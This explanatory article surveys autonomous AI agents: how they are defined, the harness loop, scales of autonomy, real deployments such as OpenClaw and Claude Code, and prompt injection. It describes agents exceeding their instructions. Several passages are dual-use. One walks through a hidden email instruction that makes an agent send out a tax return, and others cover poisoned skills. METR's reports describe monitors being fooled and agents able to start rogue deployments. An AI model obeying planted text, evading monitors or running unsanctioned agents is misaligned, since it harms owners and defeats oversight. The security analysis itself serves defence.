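# Autonomous AI agents with broad access and little oversight: their risks and why they are deployed

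## What makes an AI system an autonomous agent rather than a simpler tool?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The agent may open web pages, edit files, run commands or send messages, and it keeps going until it judges the task done. A simpler tool answers or predicts, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Simpler tools include chatbots that only converse, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and any program that calls a language model at a set point in a sequence of steps that someone wrote in advance.

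There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s, when computer scientists first adopted the word, and finds that it continues among the companies that sell agents today. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. *ASTELD*, a classification scheme for agents (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), gives criteria that are easier to apply: a language model controls the software, keeps a record from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, calls on outside tools, and may act without a person approving each step. These criteria exclude chatbots without tools and ordinary automation, which no language model controls. The last criterion would also exclude some products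 that are commonly called agents but ask for approval before every action. It makes more sense to count those as agents too, and to treat how often they ask as a matter of degree.

### One task, four systems

Suppose a researcher has 200 papers on one blood-pressure drug. Each paper reports, somewhere, the average fall in blood pressure among patients who took it. The researcher wants those 200 averages, the dose in each trial, and a statistical test of whether higher doses go with larger falls.

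A specialised program trained only to find blood-pressure readings in text could do part of this. The researcher gives it the papers, gets back a table and runs the test in a statistics package. The developers fixed the program's steps, it can access only the files the researcher gives it, and the researcher can check and correct the table before running the test. The program will probably miss readings that appear only in charts, in the same way every time.

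A researcher who uses a chatbot to extract a number from each of 200 papers directs every step. They paste in a paper, ask for the number, copy the answer into a spreadsheet and move on to the next paper. The chatbot can access only what appears in the conversation, and it does nothing until the researcher types again, so the researcher can intervene after every response.

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer replaces the typing with a script that opens each file, sends the text to a language model with the same question, puts the reply into a table and, after the last paper, runs a test the programmer picked beforehand. The model's replies fill in the table but do not determine which step comes next. The script can access one folder, one table and the service that hosts the model. People can intervene while they write the script and at any checkpoints they build into it, such as a pause to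 review the table before the test runs.

An agent gets the goal and some tools, and works out the steps itself as it goes. It might read a few papers, find that some give the number only in an online supplement, and fetch it from the publisher's site. It might then write a short program to read values off charts, notice that the results are badly skewed, and replace the obvious statistical test with another. Its tools determine what it can access, in this case the folder, the web, a place to run code and perhaps the researcher's library login. Depending on the set-up, a person may be able to intervene before every action, before a few risky ones, at any moment by interrupting, or only once the results arrive.

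The pipeline and the agent may well run on the very same model. The difference lies in the program around it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program that surrounds the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers call this program the harness. It first assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list and descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folder the agent is working in and what it is allowed to do there, and finally the user's request.

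The model can reply with a message to the user or with a tool call, which requests a single action such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. This repeats until a reply contains only a message, which may report that the work is finished or contain a question for the user. For the blood-pressure job, the first call might list the files in the folder, the second might open a paper, and the third might write a number into a file. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls before the user receives a message.

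The model only produces text that names an action. The harness carries out that action, such as editing a file or opening a website, so it is the natural place for a developer to put a check. Whatever the tools return, including the full text of a stranger's paper, goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions.

An agent's memory is mostly this growing prompt. Codex resends the whole history with every call, but each model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle in one call, and 200 papers can fill it. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. Compaction can lose details, and if it drops the researcher's remark at paper 12 that readings from patients lying down do not count, the agent will continue without that instruction. For information that must outlast a session, developers usually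 attach an external store that the agent can search. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this long-term memory.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software act under someone's account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive files only if the user switches on a dedicated tool, gives it a browser and a login, or lets it run code and supplies an access token. A login tends to carry all the account's permissions, so an agent that needs it to read one document can often do everything else the account allows. One remedy is to remove credentials before the agent starts work. The cloud version of Codex does this with secrets, which are present only during set-up, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

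A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. By default, Codex on a user's own machine can write only in the current working folder and has no network connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, another page of the product's documentation, explains that these limits also apply to any other program the agent starts by command. But Bolin notes that tools the user connects from outside suppliers run outside the Codex sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

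### Capability, autonomy and access

Capability is roughly how hard a task the model can finish. Autonomy is how much the agent may decide and do without a person choosing or approving the step. Access is the data, accounts, software and networks that it can reach. People often confuse the three, partly because new products tend to increase all of them at once. Stein separates them in nearly the same way, tying autonomy to the system's configuration, the difficulty of the goals an agent can pursue to its model and memory, and the range of its actions to its tools.

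OpenAI's Codex lets users set the agent's access and its oversight separately. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can access, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for permission.

A user can increase an agent's autonomy without changing its model or sandbox by loosening the approval policy. An agent that used to stop for approval before running any command outside a trusted list then runs routine commands in its folder without stopping.

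Access can also change while oversight stays the same. Suppose the approval policy is "never", so the agent acts without requesting approval. In a read-only sandbox, it can only read files. With the sandbox off, the same model under the same policy can change files across the machine and use the network freely.

A user can make the agent more capable by switching to a stronger model while leaving its reach and permissions unchanged. The agent may then be able to read a chart that the previous model could not.

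*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes two hypothetical agents. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application with nobody watching, so it has a great deal of autonomy and almost no access. The other has many tools but keeps going back to its user for feedback, so it has broad access but little autonomy.

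In practice, the settings interact. When Codex asks for approval, it is often asking to go beyond the sandbox, and if the user agrees, it gets that access for that action. Turning approvals off while leaving the sandbox on therefore reduces what the agent can reach, because it can no longer ask for access beyond the sandbox. The three properties are separable, but a person who changes one should check whether the others have changed too.

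Researchers and lawmakers do not always distinguish an AI system's autonomy from its capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task that it completes from start to finish above a set success rate, with complexity measured mainly in steps. This is a useful measure of capability, but an agent could get the top score and still need its owner's permission before every step. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, found that legal definitions persistently confuse what a model can do with the design of the system around it. This confusion matters in practice because a rule that applies only to highly capable models could miss a weak model that has the login to a bank account.

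### Two scales of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on a five-level scale by how much the model controls what the program does. Its four authors all work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The blood-pressure task can illustrate each level.

At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, so a pipeline writes every reply into the table. At the second level, the output determines which of several branches written by a programmer the program follows. If the reply is "no value found", for example, the program sets the paper aside for the researcher. At the third level, the output determines which function runs and with what inputs, such as a chart reader for one paper and a table reader for another. At the fourth level, it also determines the next step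 and whether the program continues, which is the loop that Bolin describes. At the fifth level, the model writes new code and runs it.

On Mitchell and colleagues' scale of AI autonomy, people keep some control at every level below the top, even if they only decide which functions exist. At the top, the system alone is in control, and their paper concludes that developers should stop short of this level. Chatbots and specialised programs are at the bottom, while a fixed pipeline can reach the middle. The line between a simpler tool and an agent is just above the middle, where the model starts deciding whether to continue.

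Feng and colleagues instead define levels of autonomy by the role the system leaves to its user. They illustrate the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same throughout. The blood-pressure task could also illustrate these levels.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the 200 papers |
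|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The researcher plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a paper on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work. The researcher edits the plan, keeps the statistics, and can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on which readings count. The researcher can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
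| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the researcher only when it is stuck, needs a login, or reaches an action that requires consent. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The researcher can read a log of its activity and press an off-switch. |

Real products fall at different levels of this scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate a web browser for the user, at levels 4 and 5. The level can also vary within one product. The index put ordinary chat in an assistant at level 1 and the same assistant's "deep research" mode anywhere from 3 to 5.

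The two scales can rank the same pair of agents in opposite order. Suppose an agent writes its own code to read values off charts but waits for the researcher's consent before each run. It belongs at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table because the model creates and executes new code. (Their text is narrower, referring to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent in a tight sandbox.) It ranks low on Feng and colleagues' scale because the user is involved in every action. The unattended calculator agent ranks high on Feng and colleagues' scale but only modestly on Mitchell and colleagues', since the model just chooses inputs for a function someone else wrote.

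Which scale to use depends on the risk being assessed. A security engineer who wants to know what the software could do if every human check failed will learn more from the scale based on program control. Someone who wants to know whether a person will see a mistake before it takes effect needs the scale based on the user's role. Neither scale measures access, so an agent that can open one folder and an agent that can open a hospital's records can be at the same level on either.

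### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues built their scale to argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that more is not automatically better. Much writing about agents instead treats autonomy as an automatic result of better models. They point out that a developer can build any of the five levels with the same model, tools and environment. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple and well defined. They see capability as useful at every level, since a stronger model also makes a better assistant to a researcher who keeps all the decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds only limited justification for level 5, mainly where the user's involvement would make the result worse, as with material too complex for the user to follow, or where the agent runs in a closed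 environment and its mistakes cannot affect anything outside it.

Developers do seem able to set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and evidence from actual use fits this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The longest 0.1% of runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas each release should have produced a jump if capability alone determined run length. Anthropic concedes that run length is a rough proxy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and because the population of users was changing. Still, the company concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which is possible only if autonomy and capability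 can vary separately.

The argument is weaker in claiming that the decision belongs to the developer, because an agent released at level 2 may not stay at that level. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The product supplies the defaults. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval of each action unless the user switches that off. The model also sometimes stops to ask a question when it could have continued, and training influences how often it does so.

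A human approval step can also provide little real oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when a reviewer approves everything, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its configuration states. To establish the real level, the paper calls for records of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals that testers insert. Feng and colleagues similarly observe that a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one easy click of consent carries much the same risk as an agent that needs no consent.

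Autonomy is hard to measure separately from capability, even for people who insist on the difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is rated level 5. If it fails, a user helps a little more each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round because it lacks the skill or because its developers made it wait for an answer that never came. The test assigns the same level in both cases, so the score still partly reflects capability.

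A single scale of autonomy leaves out much else about an agent. Li and colleagues classify agents on six axes: level of autonomy, software architecture, built-in security, how the agent connects to tools, how it organises execution (one loop, several agents in conversation, or a graph of steps) and where it runs. Where an agent runs matters because it can affect what the agent has access to. An agent on the researcher's own laptop may be able to read everything else on the disk, while the same agent on a supplier's server may see only the papers that the researcher uploaded. Li and colleagues classified eight widely used platforms, and none of them both ran on the user's own device and had the level of security that large companies expect. They recorded two levels of autonomy for one of the eight, the personal assistant OpenClaw, because it is designed to require approval for every action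 but many users set it to "allow always".

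## How much access and freedom do agents get in practice?

At the end of 2026, some personal agents can read their owner's email and run commands on the owner's computer at any hour, while some office agents can do little more than update records in one company's databases. OpenClaw, an assistant whose users often set approvals to "allow always", is near the permissive end.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The program is open source, so anyone can read, change and run its code. It uses an outside language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and its owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026). Observer's *Sam Altman’s Acqui-Hire of OpenClaw’s Peter Steinberger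 May Define ChatGPT’s Future* (2026) lists among its abilities sending email, answering messages, checking the owner in for flights, adding calendar events, running scripts and modifying files. OpenClaw's documentation also suggests connecting Gmail for summaries and follow-ups, and letting the agent fill in web forms through a browser.

Many owners leave OpenClaw running day and night on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. According to its README, the agent's tools run directly on that machine in the main session unless the owner configures a sandbox. Without one, the agent's commands can generally reach whatever the owner's account on the computer can reach. By default, though, the agent does not process a stranger's direct messages until the owner approves a pairing code. This check does not cover the emails and web pages the agent reads.

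In the agent loop described earlier, a run begins when a user types a request, but OpenClaw can also start runs on a schedule. According to *Heartbeat migration*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, setting up the program creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. The agent waits until it has no other work, goes through its instructions in the same conversation it has with its owner, and sends the owner a message if something needs attention. If nothing does, it returns a code that suppresses the message, so the owner may not notice the check. The owner can limit the job to certain hours, rewrite it or permanently delete it. Each job also has a private notepad that the agent may update during a run, so the agent can write part of the instructions for its next check.

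Owners extend the agent with "skills", which are packages of written instructions, often with some code, for a particular kind of task. Owners share these skills on a site called ClawHub. A skill can use the access the agent already has, so anyone who installs one is trusting its writer with that access. Researchers had found malicious skills by February 2026.

OpenClaw spread very quickly, though the available numbers measure interest better than use. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) counted 247,000 stars in March 2026 on GitHub, where the code is hosted. A star is a bookmark that people can add without running the program. OpenClaw's July announcement of its new foundation reported 4.5 million new "claws", the project's word for its agents, a week. The project has an interest in a large figure, and the announcement does not give the number of agents that stay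 in use. The university plausibly attributes the growth to ease of use. Earlier agent software required people to write code and understand how the parts fitted together, whereas OpenClaw required only that they could type a WhatsApp message.

Meta reportedly wanted to acquire OpenClaw but also banned its own employees from using it, citing privacy risks. Security specialists told Observer that leaks had exposed access keys, conversation transcripts and unencrypted passwords. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 to lead its work on personal agents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this work would become central to the company's products. OpenClaw passed to a non-profit foundation whose donors include OpenAI.

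Large companies then began to package the same design with more controls. The chip maker NVIDIA released NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw along with a secured environment to run it in. Microsoft announced Scout, a line of always-on office agents built on OpenClaw's technology, each with its own identity. A separate identity lets an employer limit and log what the agent does without affecting the account of the person it works for. An OpenClaw agent that uses its owner's Gmail login has no such separate identity.

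### Agents for browsing, office work and coding

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the broadest comparison of commercial agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. It covers thirty products: twelve chat assistants with tools, five agents that operate a browser, computer or phone, and thirteen platforms on which companies build agents for office work.

Browser agents differ most in how they behave once the user has given them a task. Perplexity's Comet works on its own, and the user cannot easily steer it until it finishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* groups ChatGPT Agent with the chat assistants, although the agent also operates websites. It asks for consent before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. It runs in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, so it does not start with access to the user's own disk. Browser agents usually ask for consent only before high-risk steps such as logins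 and payments.

Office agents often have more freedom once they are running than while they are being designed. An employee sets up the agent by choosing what will trigger it, which tools it has and which actions need approval. After that, a new email or a changed database entry can start it with nobody present. The set-up process for Breeze, a product of the business-software company HubSpot, requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval, at the highest of the five levels of autonomy. Breeze's access is much more limited, since it works mainly inside the customer's own databases and business tools.

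Coding agents that work in a command window, such as Claude Code, usually ask before they edit a file or run a command. Users can loosen these rules, as the settings for Codex showed, so an agent may have more freedom in practice than it has by default.

Public documentation described a way to pause or stop agents for only 20 of the 30 products. For four others, including platforms from IBM and HubSpot, the researchers found no documented stop option even though the agents could run on their own. Some office platforms offered only a switch that stops every agent at once.

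Buyers can find out little about how safe these products are. Of 240 entries on safety in the index, 135 were empty because the developers had published nothing. Twenty-five of the thirty products had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers worked from public documents without testing the products, and only four companies sent substantive corrections, so a product with an empty entry may still have a safeguard that its developer never described. But buyers have the same documents to rely on when they choose an agent.

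The thirty products are also not typical of all agents in use. To qualify, a product had to be general-purpose, able to act with little supervision, and either popular or made by a prominent company, which excluded small agents built for one job. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that deployed agents tend to be simple and supervised by people.

Adoption surveys do not show how common agents with broad access and little oversight are. In mid-2025 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. That figure counts a company testing one read-only agent the same as a company running a thousand agents with payment rights. McKinsey also sells advice on agents, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

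### How people use the freedom they can give

Records of actual use are more informative than surveys, and Anthropic has published the most detailed records. Its study of Claude Code measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users was doubling.

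New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step in advance to watching the work as it happens. That may be right, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also probably differed from most other users from the start.

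Agents also sometimes pause on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than its users interrupted it. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches. In about 12% of its pauses, it asked for missing credentials or access, and the user had to decide, perhaps in a hurry, whether to give it more access.

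For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could see individual tool calls but not whole sessions. It had Claude classify almost a million of them:

| What the classification found | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Some safeguard appeared to be present, such as limited permissions or an approval rule | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
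| The work was software engineering | nearly 50% |

These figures suggest that most agent activity in early 2026 was supervised and easy to undo. They probably overstate the supervision, because in Anthropic's checks Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical.

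Irreversible actions make up roughly 8,000 calls in the sample. Their share of all calls also needs careful interpretation, because long coding sessions with hundreds of small file edits account for much of the total. An agent that mainly answers customers' emails would have a far higher share. The data come from only one supplier, Anthropic, which could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the riskiest calls may have been security tests.

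### Inside the AI companies

The companies that develop the strongest models use them before anyone else does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this use for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor them.

Agents at these companies often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that had strict requirements for human oversight of their actions, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article that argues for mandatory outside testing. The law firm Akerman puts the finding a little more narrowly, saying that during the assessment METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on permissions or mandatory human review. Some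 systems may therefore have had limits, and one company did give its agents separate login credentials with tailored restrictions. But permissions that suit an employee's whole job are broader than a single task requires, which the security rule of least privilege would not allow.

Several of the companies relied on other AI systems to monitor the agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that these monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. To test Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher worked inside the company, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher had a large advantage over a real agent, because nobody was monitoring their notes and brainstorming. METR judged that monitors with access to these would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

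METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It based its view of the motive partly on a catalogue of incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions. It also concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Both conclusions describe early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

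Agents can have broad permissions without running the research by themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR returned to Anthropic from August to October 2026, staff said research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. There were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders have to trust METR on much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

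OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. The typical researcher still made heavy use of agents, worth $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

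### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the difficulty of the work, not by how long an agent can run unattended. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore likely to complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually needs much less time than the person.

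In August 2025, METR reported a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Horizons had grown exponentially among models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and METR reported no sign that the growth was slowing. By May 2026 the measure had reached a ceiling, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours for everyday research, well below that ceiling. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real workplaces. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both its agents' success and how long the tasks would take humans.

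METR gives reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, while real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The people it pays to do the tasks lack that background, so they take longer than a company's own staff would, which lengthens the measured horizon. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

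A manager deciding how large a job to give an agent without supervision also needs a success rate higher than 50%. METR publishes a second horizon at 80% success but not one at 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

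## How can a web page or an email take control of an agent?

An attacker can take control of an agent without its owner's password by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent obeys the planted text as if its user had written it. Agents are vulnerable because the agent loop puts the user's request and everything the tools return into one prompt.

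### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have a similar weakness. Many websites used to build commands in SQL, a database language, by inserting whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed SQL could make the database execute it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix.

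A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from the material the model is meant to work on. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may follow that instruction.

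The software developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful largely because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. An owner may, for example, tell an agent to carry out the requests in an accountant's email. An agent that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would fail at that job, so the model has to judge which instructions the owner would want it to follow. It bases that judgment partly on text that an attacker may have written.

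### How a hidden sentence becomes a leak

Suppose an agent can read its owner's mailbox and documents and can send email. Every morning it summarises the new messages. A stranger sends the owner a newsletter with a hidden instruction for any assistant reading it to send the owner's tax return to an outside address.

The harness fetches the newsletter and adds its text, including the hidden sentence, to the prompt. This step requires exposure to untrusted content. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, it requests a search of the owner's documents, and the harness runs it because the agent has permission. This step requires access to private data. The model then requests to send an email with the tax return attached. This step requires a way to send data out. Afterwards the agent writes its summary as usual, and the owner may notice nothing.

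Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". This theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For instance, if the agent could not contact anyone outside, the model might still obey the sentence, but it could not send the tax return out.

It is difficult to block every route by which an agent can send out stolen data. A request for a web page or an image can carry stolen text in its address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of leak, including Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft Copilot. The makers fixed almost all of these leaks promptly, usually by blocking the particular route, but a user who connects tools from several suppliers can easily create a new route.

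Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on widely used products. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity used malicious calendar invitations to make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive emails. Another company, PromptArmor, hid text in a one-pixel font on a web page disguised as a programming guide. Willison recounts that Google's coding agent Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through its browser.

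The trifecta describes data theft, but an injected instruction can do other damage without all three conditions. An agent that can delete files or make payments can harm its owner without sending any secrets out. The effect can also outlast the session if the agent saves the attacker's instruction to its long-term memory and retrieves it later.

If the owner pasted the newsletter into a chatbot with no tools, the hidden sentence would be only a nuisance. The summary might contain an odd remark about a tax return, which the owner would probably ignore, but the chatbot has no credentials to open or send the document. For a system with tools, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use those tools directly, and to judge the possible damage accordingly. Some products called chatbots are also at risk, because a chat window that loads images from the web can leak parts of the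 conversation.

OpenClaw can have all three parts of the trifecta as soon as its owner connects an email account, because OpenClaw's pairing code does not cover incoming mail. If the owner has told it to check the mail on its half-hourly schedule, it may read a malicious message with nobody present.

### Poisoned add-ons

An attacker can also openly offer the instructions as an add-on. OpenClaw owners deliberately install these add-ons, called skills, from ClawHub, so the agent uses a skill's instructions as part of its normal work.

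Li and colleagues report that Koi Security first audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. The total rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened. These counts don't show how many owners installed a malicious skill. In OpenClaw's early months, ClawHub did not require code review before a skill was published, and the project had no security response team. Li and colleagues argue that the features that made OpenClaw easy for non-programmers to use, including its open marketplace and its access to the whole computer, also created its most serious vulnerabilities.

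Reviewing an add-on once may not be enough, because a later version can be harmful even if the reviewed one was safe. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an email add-on, postmark-mcp, whose supplier published 15 clean versions before releasing one that copied users' email to an outsider.

OpenClaw has also had many conventional software flaws. Public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for it by April 2026. One flaw, nicknamed ClawJacked, was of a type that lets a malicious website connect to the agent through a visitor's browser. This attack doesn't depend on deceiving the model. Developers can fix such a flaw with an ordinary update, but they have no comparable fix for prompt injection.

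### How often attacks succeed

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against what it considered very strong injection attacks. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025). The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for competing models reached 92%.

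Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* attempts. With *p* at 4.7%, it is 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan's measured rates are lower, probably because some set-ups resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so repeated attempts on the same target are not independent.

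Later models do much better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gave way to 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15, as The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A comparison that Anthropic published puts this result beside those of other models:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
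| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Even a 0.2% success rate can be high enough for an attacker who sends the same message to many people. If 100,000 agents each read it once, and it works as often as the attacks in the test did, about 200 can be expected to follow its instructions, whether or not the attempts are independent.

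Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface by reading the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that reads only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of a browser agent.

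OpenAI's own tests also show that planted text works better than a user's open attempt to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. When the malicious instructions were in material that a tool returned, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. These are rates per attempt in test environments, so they do not give the chance of a breach in real use.

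A model's price is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios drawn from incidents in which people had misled real agents, often by pretending to have authority. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely, but the results show that changing an agent's model can greatly change how vulnerable it is to such attacks.

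Companies' summaries of their own tests should also be read carefully. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, highlighted what was then the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) pointed to results in the same document suggesting that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both can be true, because a model may improve on one test and get worse on another.

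### Training, filters and safer designs

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over anything that resembles an instruction in a document, and they can mark outside text as data before the model reads it. Both methods make attacks less likely to succeed, and much of the recent progress seems to come from the model itself. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time with Opus 5 two months later. But the model's actions still come from predicting text, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that works.

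A filter is a separate program that inspects what the agent reads or what it is about to do. The crudest kind blocks known phrases. David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. Willison is deeply suspicious of commercial filters that advertise a 95% detection rate, which is too low by the standards of web security.

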